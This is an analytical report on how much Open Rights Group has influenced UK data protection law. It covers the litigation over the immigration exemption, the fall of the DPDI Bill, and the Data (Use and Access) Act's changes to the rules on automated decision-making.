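# Open Rights Group's influence on UK data and AI law

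## What Open Rights Group does and how its influence can be judged

Open Rights Group (ORG) is a British organisation that campaigns on privacy, free speech and the use of personal data. It began in 2005 with an online pledge by the journalist Danny O'Brien to give £5 a month to a UK digital rights group if 1,000 other people would do the same. A last-minute appeal on the blog BoingBoing brought in the final 33 names, according to a signatory who wrote about it for openDemocracy. Jim Killock has been executive director since January 2009, according to his ORG staff profile.

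ORG is small. The latest accounts on its *Finances* page cover the fourteen months from 1 November 2023 to 31 December 2024, because ORG changed its financial year. Its *Annual Report* for that period gives an income of £847,119 and an average of 11 employees. That income is equivalent to about £726,000 a year, slightly less than the £737,505 ORG received in the previous twelve months. Grants made up 69 per cent of the fourteen-month income, and the two largest came from the Open Society Foundations (£179,770) and the Oak Foundation (£144,763). Supporters gave £188,899, about what 2,700 people would give at the original £5 a month. The law exempts a company of this size from audit, and ORG's accountants expressed no opinion on the figures.

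Members elect two of Open Rights Group's directors every two years, according to its *Who We Are*, and all the directors are unpaid. An advisory council of technologists, academics and activists informs policy, and volunteers run local groups in 11 towns and cities. ORG also has an email list of more than 40,000 contacts, a measure of its audience rather than its membership.

ORG has three main tools: lobbying, litigation and complaints to the data protection regulator. It uses lobbying most widely. Staff write briefings, meet ministers and officials, draft amendments for MPs and peers to put forward, and ask supporters to write to their MPs. Its litigation is mainly judicial review, in which a court decides whether a public body or a piece of secondary legislation stayed within the law. ORG spent only £17,317 on "strategic litigation" in the fourteen months, about 2 per cent of its outgoings,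 though that figure excludes staff time and any contribution from its panel of barristers and solicitors. Staff sometimes complain to the regulator in their own names, as users of the service in question. In one case ORG filed a parallel complaint in France, hoping that a firmer French response would make the British one look weak.

ORG does very little of this alone. It works with nearly 50 migrant rights organisations, has gone to court with partners, and co-chaired a civil society working group on data legislation with the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body. Working with others is sensible for an organisation with 11 employees, but it makes it hard to tell how much credit ORG deserves for any result.

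### The law behind the campaigns

Most of ORG's work on personal data relies on the UK GDPR, Britain's version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. It keeps the EU title, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). It binds any "controller", an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and gives rights to the people the data describes. A recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya lists the main rights: to be told how their data is used, to see it, to have it corrected or erased, to take it elsewhere, and to object to its use.

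These rights vary in strength. A person who objects to direct marketing can stop it outright. If a controller relies on a public task or its own "legitimate interests", it must stop using the person's data when they object, unless it can show compelling grounds that override their interests.

Automated decision-making (ADM) is the use of software to take decisions about people. Until February 2026, Article 22 of the UK GDPR gave people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that had legal or similarly significant effects on them. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?* explains that the restriction applied only where no human took part and the effect was serious, so it would not usually cover ordinary targeted marketing. The standard example of a decision it covered is the automatic refusal of an online credit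 application, and ICO's *Your rights relating to decisions being made about you without human involvement* adds recruitment without human intervention.

The bar had three exceptions. A controller could take such a decision if

- it was necessary for a contract with the person,
- domestic law required or authorised it and laid down suitable safeguards, or
- the person had given explicit consent.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person could at least demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Section 14 of the Data Protection Act 2018 (DPA 2018), which supplements the UK GDPR, set the safeguards for decisions based on domestic law. The rules were stricter for special category data, which includes data on health, ethnicity and religion, and biometrics used for identification. Even within the three exceptions, a controller could base a solely automated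 decision on such data only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest, and with safeguards in place.

Article 22 applied only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it might not apply if an official looked at the software's recommendation before approving it. The article did not specify how closely the official had to look. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (DUA Act) has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR.

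Article 23 of the UK GDPR also allows the Secretary of State to restrict most of the rights above by regulations. The restriction must respect the essence of fundamental rights, and it must be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society to protect one of a list of aims. These include public security, the prevention of crime, judicial independence and "other important objectives of general public interest". Immigration control is not on the list, so an exemption for that purpose has to rely largely on the general public interest category.

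The other set of conditions concerns what the measure itself contains. Where relevant, it must include specific provisions on eight matters:

- the purposes of the processing,
- the categories of data,
- the scope of the restriction,
- safeguards against abuse,
- the controllers who may use it,
- storage periods,
- the risks to people's rights, and
- people's right to learn of the restriction, unless telling them would defeat its purpose.

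A government can therefore have a good reason for an exemption and still breach Article 23 by drafting it too loosely. ORG argued this in its challenge to the immigration exemption, a provision of the DPA 2018 that lets immigration control override data rights.

Enforcement fell to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Anyone who thinks a controller has mishandled their data can complain to the ICO, which must investigate "to the extent appropriate" and tell the complainant the outcome. Under section 166 of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, a complainant can go to a tribunal if the ICO fails to take appropriate steps, or lets three months pass without reporting progress or a result. The tribunal can order the ICO to respond, to take particular steps or to finish by a certain date, but it cannot decide the complaint itself under this section.

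The law therefore requires little of the ICO when it handles a complaint. In a consultation on complaint handling, the ICO (2025) noted that the Court of Appeal had confirmed in 2023 the regulator's broad discretion over how far to investigate and what form the outcome takes. Its published policy, *Data protection framework*, lists the factors that lead it to examine a complaint more closely, including serious harm, large numbers of people affected and a fit with its own strategic priorities. It may simply keep other complaints on file. Since June 2026 controllers have had to run their own complaints procedure, and the law firm Linklaters reports that the regulator will in most cases expect people to use it first. The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions, with existing powers intact, on 30 September 2026, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's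 *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

### How a bill becomes law

A government bill goes through the House of Commons and the House of Lords, in either order. In each House it has a formal first reading, then a second reading at which members debate its principle. At committee stage, members examine the bill clause by clause and propose amendments. A small committee with a government majority usually does this in the Commons, while any peer may take part in the Lords. The whole House can amend the bill again at report stage, and a third reading completes its passage through that House. The two Houses then exchange the bill until they agree on one text, and Royal Assent makes it an Act.

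Peers often table an amendment in committee only to get an explanation from the minister, and then withdraw it. The important votes in the Lords tend to come later, at report stage. When a peer tables an ORG-drafted amendment in committee, it therefore shows only that someone in Parliament was willing to raise the point. A minister may also concede part of the argument later, in a government amendment with different wording or in an assurance to the House.

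When Parliament dissolves for an election, every unfinished bill falls. In the few days between the announcement of the election and the end of the session, known as the "wash-up", the government and the opposition agree which bills to pass quickly, and the rest fall. A bill can fall in this way because it was contentious, because it was not far enough along, or because the government had other priorities. The Data Protection and Digital Information Bill (DPDI Bill) fell at the 2024 election, and how much credit its opponents can take depends largely on which of these reasons applied.

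### How to apportion credit

Judging ORG's influence means asking what would probably have happened without it, and then who else acted. The first question is the right place to start, but it isn't enough by itself. Suppose two organisations were each ready to bring the same lawsuit and one of them did. Without that claimant, the other would have sued and the judgment would have been much the same. On a strict reading of the first question, the claimant would get no credit for a case it fought and won, which is too harsh. The second question often has a more definite answer, since court papers name the parties and Hansard, the official record of debates, names the speakers.

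Judging influence also means checking whether the result lasted. A government that loses a judicial review can usually remake the measure in a form that satisfies the judges, and a bill that falls can return under another title. A two-year delay has some value for the people the measure would have affected, but it should be counted as a delay and not as a lasting change.

These questions lead to a rough scale with four grades.

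| Result | What the evidence has to show |
|---|---|
| Decisive | ORG's own action settled the outcome, and nobody else was likely to have achieved it at about the same time |
| Contributory | The outcome went ORG's way and ORG did identifiable work towards it, alongside other groups or other causes |
| Heard, not adopted | Legislators, judges or officials took up ORG's argument on the record, but its proposal did not become law or practice |
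| No visible effect | Nothing outside ORG's own publications connects its work to what happened |

The line between decisive and contributory influence will be the hardest to draw. When two organisations sue together, they share the credit unless there is good reason to think that one would have sued alone. The grades apply to single results because one campaign can win a concession on one clause and none on the next.

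ORG's own account of its record is useful evidence of what it did, but weak evidence of its influence. Open Rights Group's *Victories* lists court rulings and abandoned government plans alongside the launch of its Scottish branch, its first conference and a comedy video. It also includes the UK's decision not to implement the EU Copyright Directive. ORG may have contributed to that decision, but Brexit is a major alternative explanation. Britain left the EU in January 2020, and its obligation to follow new EU law ended that December, about six months before the directive's deadline.

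ORG has ordinary reasons to claim influence. It gets more than two thirds of its income from grants and has to show funders that the money achieved something, and its members like to hear that they won. Nobody outside an organisation checks the narrative part of its annual report. In its own, ORG wrote that the fall of the DPDI Bill was "a direct result" of its campaigning, one sentence after attributing it to the dissolution of Parliament. Counts of activity do not settle such claims either. Nearly 500 people used ORG's online tool to contact candidates before the 2024 election, which shows effort and some reach, but not what the candidates later did.

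ORG's campaign on eVisas, which was separate from its work on the data bills, shows how the scale works. In 2024 ORG opposed the Home Office's plan to replace physical immigration documents with an online-only eVisa. It published a critical report, more than 700 people wrote to their MPs, and the Home Office met ORG twice. The government postponed the full rollout from January 2025 to April and then to June, and ORG called its work "crucial" in securing further delays. The meetings place the campaign at least at "heard", and the timing of the delays is consistent with a contribution. But ORG's annual report quotes no official who gave its objections as the reason, and the scheme had visible technical faults that could have forced a postponement anyway. On this evidence, "contributory" is plausible but "crucial" is unproven. ORG's admissions are more credible than its claims of success because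 it has no motive to invent them. For instance, ORG concedes in the same report that the government's revised immigration exemption fell short of what it had argued for.

Official records, by contrast, understate outside influence. Ministers rarely credit a pressure group with changing their minds. A government amendment carries a minister's name whoever first suggested the wording, and a peer can read out a briefing without mentioning who wrote it. Departments sometimes drop an idea before publishing it because they expect opposition, which leaves no trace in Hansard. The ICO, the regulator, uses complaints it does not pursue to spot trends and inform its wider work, so a complaint that seemed to fail may have had some effect later. This is why the lowest grade is "no visible effect". A record that does not mention ORG is evidence that it had less influence, and stronger evidence where a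 minister or judge gave detailed reasons that did not include ORG's argument, but it does not prove that ORG had none.

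## The court challenge to the immigration exemption

ORG spent more than five years in court fighting the immigration exemption, a single paragraph of Schedule 2 to the DPA 2018. The exemption let an organisation set aside a person's data rights where respecting them "would be likely to prejudice" effective immigration control, or the investigation of anything that might undermine it. It covered the rights to be told how one's data is used, to see it, to have it erased, to restrict its use and to object. The Data Protection Act 1998 had no such exemption. The Court of Appeal noted in *The Open Rights Group v SSHD* (2021) that private bodies and individuals, including landlords, could use the exemption as well as the Home Office.

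Suppose the Home Office refuses a man permission to stay because its records, which confuse him with somebody else, show that he lived abroad for two years. His solicitor makes a subject access request, the usual way to get a copy of a person's file. A caseworker decides that the travel records and case notes might help him tailor his evidence, and uses the exemption to withhold them. He still has the right to have wrong data corrected, but he cannot ask the Home Office to correct an entry he has never seen. He has to contest the refusal without knowing the evidence behind it. The 2018 exemption did not itself require the Home Office to tell him that it had used the exemption, or to record why.

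The example is invented, but it describes a real problem. According to Hansard (2024) for 5 March, the Liberal Democrat peer Baroness Hamwee told the Lords that solicitors had been unable to find out what the Home Office believed about their clients. Home Office records were also unreliable. A 2016 review for the borders inspectorate examined cases where a search of the department's database had marked someone as disqualified from holding a bank account, and found that 10 per cent of the results were wrong. In the second quarter of 2017, 47 per cent of appeals against immigration decisions succeeded.

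The Home Office wanted the exemption because a person who learns from a file that officers are about to detain them may abscond, and because travel records can expose a sham marriage if the person does not know anyone is collecting them.

The Home Office used the exemption heavily. In the first year of the DPA 2018 it received 27,984 requests for immigration and border data, and caseworkers took 18,332 of them forward. They relied on the exemption in 10,823 cases, or 59 per cent of responses, which some accounts probably round to 60. The High Court's judgment in *The3Million v Home Secretary* (2023) gives 66 per cent for the first five months of an amended version that took effect on 31 January 2022. The Home Office minister Lord Sharpe told the Lords that the department used the exemption "not very often", then gave a figure of around 70 per cent for the year to October 2023. *Immigration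 Exemption judged unlawful, excessive, wrong by Court of Appeal*, ORG's announcement of the 2021 ruling, gives the highest figure, "as many as 72%" of requests, although the ruling itself gives 59. The figures in the judgments come from Home Office evidence and are safer to use.

All of these percentages count requests, not the amount of data withheld. A Home Office check of 100 decisions found no blanket redaction. Most redactions were small, and most concerned the Warnings Index, a database of people and documents of interest to the authorities. If caseworkers routinely remove that entry, they can use the exemption in most cases and still release most of each file. This favours the Home Office, but it was checking its own work, and even a short redaction can withhold the most important entry in a file.

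### The first case, 2018 to 2021

ORG sued jointly with the3million, a grassroots organisation of EU citizens living in the UK that formed after the 2016 referendum. They filed for judicial review on 24 August 2018, three months after the exemption came into force. The3million's legal adviser, the immigration solicitor Luke Piper, supplied the witness statement on Home Office errors. The campaign group Liberty intervened in support. The ICO also intervened in support, but made the more limited argument that an immigration exemption could be lawful in principle and that this one was disproportionate without statutory guidance on its use.

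Mr Justice Supperstone dismissed the claim on 3 October 2019. He held that immigration control was plainly an important public interest. He also held that the government did not have to prove the exemption "strictly necessary", because the exemption did not itself take away anyone's rights and only allowed a controller to do so where the facts of a case justified it. The safeguards, he ruled, could be in other parts of data protection law and official guidance rather than in the exemption. In EIN's *Open Rights Group and the3million to appeal after High Court dismisses challenge*, the two groups responded that the exemption took away people's ability to correct errors that could decide whether they stayed in the country.

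The Court of Appeal reversed this on 26 May 2021. The central issue was the eight matters that Article 23(2) of the UK GDPR requires a restriction to cover where relevant. The government argued that these were topics to bear in mind, which any part of UK law could deal with, and that the general rules of the GDPR and the Human Rights Act already did so.

Lord Justice Warby rejected that reading, and the other two judges agreed. The list is in mandatory terms and requires "specific" provisions. The directive that preceded the GDPR had no such list, so the EU legislature must have added it for a purpose, and the government's reading left it with none. He also relied on EU rulings about the retention of phone and internet records and the transfer of airline passenger data, in which the EU's Court of Justice had repeatedly refused to accept that safeguards elsewhere in the legal system could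 justify a broadly worded power. In 2020 the court had applied the same approach to Article 23. Warby's underlying reason was that a general instruction to act proportionately gives people little protection unless the legislature has considered how the restriction will affect them and written rules to match. The exemption contained nothing on any of the eight matters, so it was unlawful.

This was a narrower win than ORG had sought, because Warby had found an omission that the government could repair. The court agreed with Supperstone that the exemption served a legitimate aim. Warby was sympathetic to the argument that the government had to show strict necessity, but he did not decide the case on it, and he found it unnecessary to rule on whether the exemption breached the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.

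On 29 October 2021 the court declared the exemption incompatible with the UK GDPR, but it suspended the declaration until 31 January 2022 to give the government time to amend it. The Home Office could therefore keep using the exemption until eight months after the judges had found it unlawful. ORG and the3million wanted the suspension to cover only public bodies. The law firm Wiggin reports in *Court of Appeal suspends declaration that the immigration exemption* that the court rejected this because private employers have heavy legal duties on immigration and a sudden change would have disrupted them.

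### The second case, 2022 to 2023

The government's amendment took effect on the day the suspension ended. Its one large and lasting concession was to confine the exemption to data processed by the Secretary of State, so landlords and employers could no longer use it. The Home Office now had to decide case by case, record its reasons, and tell the person unless doing so would cause prejudice. But the amendment left most of the detail to a separate "immigration exemption policy document", which the Home Secretary had to publish and "have regard" to but Parliament did not vote on.

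The government was warned several times that this would be inadequate. It showed a draft to the claimants and the ICO in October 2021, and both objected. The ICO wrote to the Home Office in November and again in December, when it said that the safeguards belonged in the regulations themselves. The policy document did resemble the guidance the ICO had asked for in the first case, but the Court of Appeal had since set a higher standard. The legal scholar David Erdos also had doubts, and Erdos (2023) wrote in *Leave to remain data protections immigration exemption returns to court* that the High Court had confirmed them. Liberal Democrat peers predicted in the Lords that the new version would fail in court as the old one had.

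ORG and the3million sued again in April 2022. This time they did not dispute that some immigration exemption was justified, but made six complaints about how the government had written this one. The ICO, now an interested party, backed two of them.

| Complaint about the 2022 version | ICO support | High Court, March 2023 | Court of Appeal, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Effective immigration control" is too vague a purpose | No | Lost | Lost |
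| No express test weighing prejudice against the person's interests | No | Won in part | Left undecided |
| Scope and permitted users not specified | No | Lost | Dropped |
| Safeguards against abuse not in the legislation | Yes | Won | Won |
| No storage periods | No | Lost | Lost |
| Risks to people's rights not addressed | Yes | Won | Won |

Mr Justice Saini ruled on 29 March 2023 that the government could not "outsource" the safeguards to a policy. The regulations did not fix what the policy had to contain, and ministers could rewrite it without going back to Parliament. The duty to "have regard" to it was also weak, since a public body can consider a policy and then lawfully do the opposite. On the risks to people's rights, the government could point only to an unpublished internal note. In the memorandum published alongside the regulations, it had denied that it needed to say anything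 further. Saini also accepted that the legislation had to require the decision-maker to weigh the prejudice to immigration control against the interests of the person concerned. The government's lawyers agreed that officials had to do this but argued that the wording already implied it.

He readily rejected the other complaints. Other statutes used the phrase "effective immigration control" without causing problems, the regulations named the rights affected and the only party allowed to use the exemption, and the exemption did not let the Home Office keep data longer than the ordinary rules allowed.

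The government appealed, and the Court of Appeal ruled against it on 11 December 2023. In *The3Million v SSHD* (2023), Lord Justice Singh held that the safeguards had to be specific, legally binding and approved by Parliament. Otherwise a minister could obtain the power by promising safeguards and later withdraw them without Parliament's approval. He found it unnecessary to decide whether the balancing test had to be explicit. The government asked for about six months to amend the law again. ORG, the3million and the ICO all opposed allowing more than three months, and the court allowed three.

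The two complaints that survived the appeal were the two that the ICO supported. This suggests that the regulator judged more accurately than ORG how far the courts would go. It doesn't show that the ICO won the case, because the claimants had made the same points first and Saini's reasons were based on the legal argument rather than on who made it.

### What the law now requires

The third version came into force on 8 March 2024, through the UK Government's *Data Protection Act 2018 (Amendment of Schedule 2 Exemptions) Regulations 2024* (2024). The exemption survives, and the Home Office can still withhold data. But it must now

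- decide separately for each right, and afresh on each occasion,
- take account of the person's vulnerability, their human rights, and the UK's duties to refugees, trafficking victims and children,
- use the exemption only where there is a "substantial" risk of prejudice that outweighs the harm to the person, and where doing so is necessary and proportionate, and
- record each decision to use it, with reasons, and tell the person unless that might itself cause prejudice.

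The new regulations removed the policy document. Emily Keaney, a deputy commissioner at the ICO, told the Home Office in a letter that the new text complied with Article 23(2), and urged the department to train its staff.

The December ruling did not oblige the government to include the balancing test, because the ICO had not supported the claimants' complaint on this point in court and the Court of Appeal had left it open. Lord Sharpe told peers that ministers had chosen to include it. This is good evidence that the claimants' case influenced the text beyond what the final judgment required.

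ORG did not get everything it and the3million asked for. According to Lord Sharpe's account of the consultation, which covers some of their requests, the government agreed to give details of storage periods, but only in the explanatory memorandum. It refused to change how the ICO oversees the exemption or to fix in law the wording that people receive when the Home Office uses it. The record of each decision is not public, though the ICO can ask for it. A person who thinks the Home Office has misused the exemption must complain to the ICO or sue.

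The court case fairly clearly caused the change in the law. Hamwee had opposed the exemption in 2017 when it was still in a bill, peers had objected to the first attempt to fix it in 2022, and the ICO had objected in writing before that. The government went ahead each time. It changed the law only under a court deadline, and the 2024 regulations cite the case as their reason. ORG and the3million were the claimants throughout, so they shared this decisive influence, and there is no good way to divide it between them.

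It is much less clear whether migrants now see more of their files. The Home Office used the exemption in 59, then 66, then about 70 per cent of requests, so the first round of safeguards did not make its use rarer. These figures all predate the 2024 rules, so they cannot show the effect of the second round. Lord Sharpe, for the government, said that the regulations set out safeguards which staff already applied, and that he expected no substantive change to training or guidance. The official memorandum gave the same reason for not assessing the impact. Hamwee replied that she had thought changing the safeguards "was the point". A proper test would compare how much data the Home Office withheld from each file before and after March 2024.

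### How far the win reaches

The case also affected transfers of personal data from the EU. The European Commission's 2021 adequacy decision lets such data flow freely to the UK, but it excluded data sent for immigration control, so EU bodies needed another legal basis for those transfers. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, said in Hansard (2024) for 16 December that the decision referred to ORG's case in the Court of Appeal, which must mean the ruling of May 2021. The 2024 regulations replaced the wording that the court had ruled against, which removed that ground for the exclusion before the decision came up for renewal in 2025.

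The case has limited value as a precedent within the UK. ORG could challenge a provision of an Act of Parliament only because the UK GDPR, as retained EU law, took precedence over the DPA 2018 when the two conflicted. The Retained EU Law (Revocation and Reform) Act 2023 reversed that precedence at the end of 2023, about three weeks after the final judgment. In *Clear evidence of falling data protection standards in the UK*, the law firm Bates Wells concluded that nobody could now use ORG's argument against the other exemptions in Schedule 2, such as those for crime, tax and regulators. A claimant might still ask for an "incompatibility order" under the 2023 Act, which can limit the effects of such a conflict, but the firm considered this a less certain remedy. It said that a pensioner asking for records of their pension payments, for example, now has fewer safeguards than a person asking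 for an immigration file.

The Court of Appeal had also limited the precedent by leaving the question of the balancing test undecided. The government's barrister had warned that the words "likely to prejudice" appear in many other Schedule 2 exemptions, so a ruling on the test might affect them all.

Clement-Jones first raised the problem in March 2024, when Lord Sharpe answered that he did not really understand it. He raised it again in December, when he proposed amendments at the committee stage of the DUA Bill to extend the immigration safeguards to most of the other exemptions. He argued that most exemptions in Schedule 2 fell below the standard of Article 23(2), and that the end of EU law supremacy had made another challenge like ORG's impossible. The minister, Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, did not dispute his reading of the law. She replied that most of these exemptions had been in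 use since 1998, that the court's ruling was specifically about immigration, and that the DPA 2018 already gave ministers a power to amend the others if necessary. A person refused their data under one of those exemptions cannot make ministers use that power. When Clement-Jones asked whether the government would use it only if forced to, she promised to write to him.

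## The two data bills and the rules on automated decisions

The Conservative government introduced the Data Protection and Digital Information (DPDI) Bill in July 2022 to loosen the EU data protection rules that Britain had kept after Brexit. It withdrew that bill and introduced a second version in March 2023. Open Rights Group's *Demise of the DPDI is good news for data protection* (2024) sets out the group's main objections. The bill would have made it easier for organisations to refuse people access to their data, allowed more automated decision-making, cut back the duty to assess risky projects in advance and given ministers more control over the Information Commissioner's Office. Late in 2023 the government added a power for the Department for Work and Pensions to make banks hand over account information on people who receive benefits, including the state pension.

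ORG campaigned against the bill for two years. It submitted amendments, briefed MPs and peers, and worked with migrant groups that had not usually taken part in debates about data law. It also worked with partners in the EU. In April 2024 the European Parliament's civil liberties committee wrote to a Lords committee about the bill. ORG's *Open Rights Annual Report* mentions this letter in its account of the campaign but does not claim that ORG prompted it.

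### Why the DPDI Bill fell

Rishi Sunak called the general election on 22 May 2024, when the bill was close to report stage in the Lords. Parliament finished its business two days later without passing it. That month, ORG's director, Jim Killock, said the bill's fall was "not just down to good timing" and gave civil society part of the credit. ORG's annual report later went further, calling the fall "a direct result" of campaigning.

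techUK, the trade association for technology companies, gave a more specific explanation. In *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill falls ahead of the UK* (2024), it said it understood that the bill fell because peers could not agree on the bank-account powers. techUK had no reason to flatter the campaigners, since it wanted the rest of the bill to pass. But it had a motive to blame the bank-account powers, because it had also opposed them and the government had added them with little consultation. Mishcon de Reya emphasised the election instead. It wrote that before 22 May the bill had "seemed destined to pass" if there was enough parliamentary time, because Labour largely did not oppose it.

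These accounts are compatible. Because of the election, the government needed a deal within two days, and the bank-account powers made one difficult. Without the election, it would probably have passed most of the bill, perhaps after a concession on those powers. The bill's fall was therefore not a "direct result" of campaigning in any ordinary sense.

ORG's annual report also makes a better argument, that without opposition the government could have passed the bill sooner. This is plausible, since a few more weeks might have been enough to pass it. But the government had lost nearly eight months by replacing the first version, and the report doesn't identify a stage that the campaign delayed. This evidence supports a grade of "contributory" at most, and the contribution may have been small. The victory over the bank-account powers was also brief, because Labour brought similar powers back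 in January 2025 in the Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Bill, which has since become law.

### What Labour left out

Labour introduced the DUA Bill in October 2024. It kept much of the DPDI Bill but not all of it. Mariano delli Santi wrote ORG's briefings on the new bill, and the one for the Lords, delli Santi, in *Data Use and Access Bill*, welcomed the removal of provisions that would have

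- narrowed the definition of personal data,
- let organisations refuse "vexatious" requests, an easier test for them to meet than "manifestly unfounded",
- removed several accountability duties,
- widened the use of personal data for "democratic engagement",
- let ministers set the regulator's strategic priorities,
- made people complain to an organisation before going to the regulator, and
- abolished the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner.

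The weaker rules on impact assessments were also dropped. The provision on complaints has partly returned in the new duty on controllers to run their own complaints procedure.

The minister, Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, gave some of the government's reasons in committee on 16 December 2024 (Hansard). She said she shared Lord Clement-Jones's concerns about the old impact assessment measures and was glad that the new bill did not include them. She also said the government had designed the bill "with EU adequacy in mind" and had changed proposals that worried the EU. The law firm Marks & Clerk (2026) agrees about the second reason, describing the free flow of data from the EU as the "paramount consideration" before the DUA Act and a constraint on how far the UK could change its law.

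Adequacy is therefore the best-documented cause of the omissions. Labour's own views also mattered, though it had objected to parts of the DPDI Bill rather than to the whole. ORG had made both arguments, but so had peers and other campaign groups, and EU politicians had also warned about adequacy. In its November briefing, ORG complained that the government had not engaged meaningfully with civil society before publishing the bill, which makes a large direct influence less likely. It accepted, however, that ministers had acted on some earlier criticism. ORG probably contributed to the omissions, but no minister's statement links any of them to its work.

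ORG continued to warn about adequacy after these changes. In *Briefing*, a paper for MPs, delli Santi (2025) argued that the remaining provisions would expose the EU's adequacy decision to a challenge in the EU Court of Justice, and that losing the decision would cost the UK between £1 billion and £1.6 billion. Clement-Jones twice proposed that the government formally assess the risk before the EU's review. Jones replied in committee that the government should not interfere while the review was under way.

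The European Commission examined the DUA Act and renewed the UK's adequacy decisions in December 2025, so the loss ORG feared has not happened. The new decisions run until December 2031. A court challenge is still possible, since the EU Court of Justice has twice struck down similar arrangements with the United States, but the renewal is evidence that ORG overstated the danger.

### What changed for automated decisions

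ORG's most prominent campaign on the DUA Bill was against Clause 80, which Labour had carried over from the DPDI Bill. The clause replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, which have been in force since 5 February 2026.

Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Article 22B keeps the general bar only for significant decisions that use special category data. A controller can still take such a decision with the person's explicit consent, or where a contract or the law calls for it and there is a substantial public interest. A narrower rule stops controllers from basing automated decisions on "recognised legitimate interests", a new ground for using data without the usual balancing test.

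Controllers may now fully automate all other significant decisions if they have the safeguards in Article 22C in place. They must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D lets ministers add safeguards and specify what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement. The ICO, quoted by the law firm blog Inside Privacy (2026), calls the change a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

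Suppose a bank's software rejects a woman's application for a £5,000 loan because of her income and repayment history. Before February 2026, the bank needed one of the three exceptions in Article 22, and would probably have said that automation was necessary for the contract. She could then give her side, contest the decision and ask for a human to review it. She could also argue that the exception did not apply because a human could easily have made the decision, and that the decision was therefore unlawful from the start.

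Now the bank needs no exception unless its software uses sensitive data such as her health records. She can no longer object that automation was unnecessary, but she can still ask for human intervention and contest the refusal. She may also get a better explanation. Slaughter and May (2026) report that, under the ICO's draft guidance, people must be able to "meaningfully understand the decision" and which aspects of their case influenced it, and that a general privacy notice is not enough.

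This borrower loses little in practice, but someone whose case did not fit the old exceptions loses more. For example, an employer that used software to reject job applicants might have struggled to show that this was necessary for a contract. The old law would then have barred the automated rejection unless the applicant had explicitly consented or another law allowed it. The new law permits it and leaves the applicant to challenge it afterwards.

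### How accurate ORG's warnings were

ORG was correct in its central claim that most people have lost the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision, but its public campaign sometimes went further than the bill's text justified. On 6 December 2024, ORG sent Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, a joint letter from 19 organisations, including itself, and more than 30 individuals (Open Rights Group, 2024). The signatories said that decisions like the algorithmic A-level grades of 2020 "would not be open to challenge" under the bill. But the bill gave people a right to contest solely automated decisions and to have a human intervene. In a briefing the month before, ORG had described the problem more accurately, as a burden on individuals to contest decisions for themselves.

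The briefings also dealt with the government's argument that people could still opt out by using their general right to object. delli Santi answered correctly that a controller can override an objection, but was wrong to suggest that the person must prove that their interests prevail. The controller must show compelling grounds for overriding the objection. In the loan case, a stronger reply would have been that the general right to object does not apply if the bank relies on a contract as its legal basis.

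ORG was right to worry about the ministerial powers. Clement-Jones and Viscount Colville, a crossbench peer, shared the concern, and Colville cited Uber drivers in the Netherlands whom software had flagged for fraud. A Dutch court found that human involvement in their dismissal was little more than symbolic. Under the new UK rules, such a driver would still have the safeguards. But a minister could, with the approval of both Houses, make regulations declaring that kind of review meaningful, and the driver would then lose the safeguards.

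The rules for the police, in sections 50A to 50D of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, follow the same pattern but apply only to decisions with an adverse effect. Before the change, the police could take a significant decision by software alone only if the law required or authorised it. That restriction now applies only to decisions based on sensitive data, and not if the person has given explicit consent.

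In April 2025, 26 organisations, including ORG, and five academics wrote to the home and technology secretaries about these rules. The privacy group Big Brother Watch signed first. The letter warned that the police could have the safeguards "completely disregarded" on grounds such as public security. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group that also signed, published a copy as *Law enforcement use of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

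This was partly right. The police can withhold the safeguards where necessary for one of five reasons, including the prevention of crime and national security. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement, a protection that the signatories did not mention. But the person affected may never learn of the decision and so may be unable to contest it. The Act also sets no fixed deadline for the reconsideration and doesn't specify what the police must do if the human reviewer disagrees with the software. The government said that the police rarely use ADM, so few people may have been affected so far.

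### What happened to ORG's amendments

The working group that ORG co-chaired with the Ada Lovelace Institute wrote joint briefings on the bill and worked with parliamentarians on amendments. ORG says it helped draft amendments on the ICO's independence and police access to records. It does not say this about the amendments on automated decisions, though several matched its demands.

| ORG's demand | Who took it up in the Lords | Result |
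|---|---|---|
| Drop Clause 80 | Clement-Jones, at committee and report | Withdrawn at report in return for a promised code |
| Extend Article 22 to partly automated decisions | Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron, for "predominantly" automated decisions | Government refused; no vote |
| Remove or limit ministers' powers over ADM | Viscount Camrose and Colville, at committee | Not moved; powers kept |
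| Keep the duty on police to record why they access data | Clement-Jones, at committee | Government refused; clause agreed without a vote |

There is good evidence that ORG was heard. In the December committee debate, Clement-Jones read out part of the joint letter and named ORG as its coordinator, although he misdated it to September. He also called Article 22 "a highly effective right" and said that the bill would make people "scrutinise, contest and assert their rights" against systems outside their control. Both phrases, and most of the passage around them, come from ORG's November briefing, which he did not mention at that point. However, the proposal to cover partly automated decisions predated ORG's campaign on this bill. Both ORG and Clement-Jones traced it to the ICO's response to a government consultation in 2021.

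Labour had supported stronger safeguards in opposition. Two of the amendments Clement-Jones proposed in committee were ones Jones had tabled to the DPDI Bill. One required a competent human reviewer with authority to change the decision, and the other barred automated decisions that broke equality law. As minister, Jones said that ICO guidance and existing law already covered these points. She also rejected the "predominantly" automated wording, on the grounds that such decisions would already have meaningful human involvement.

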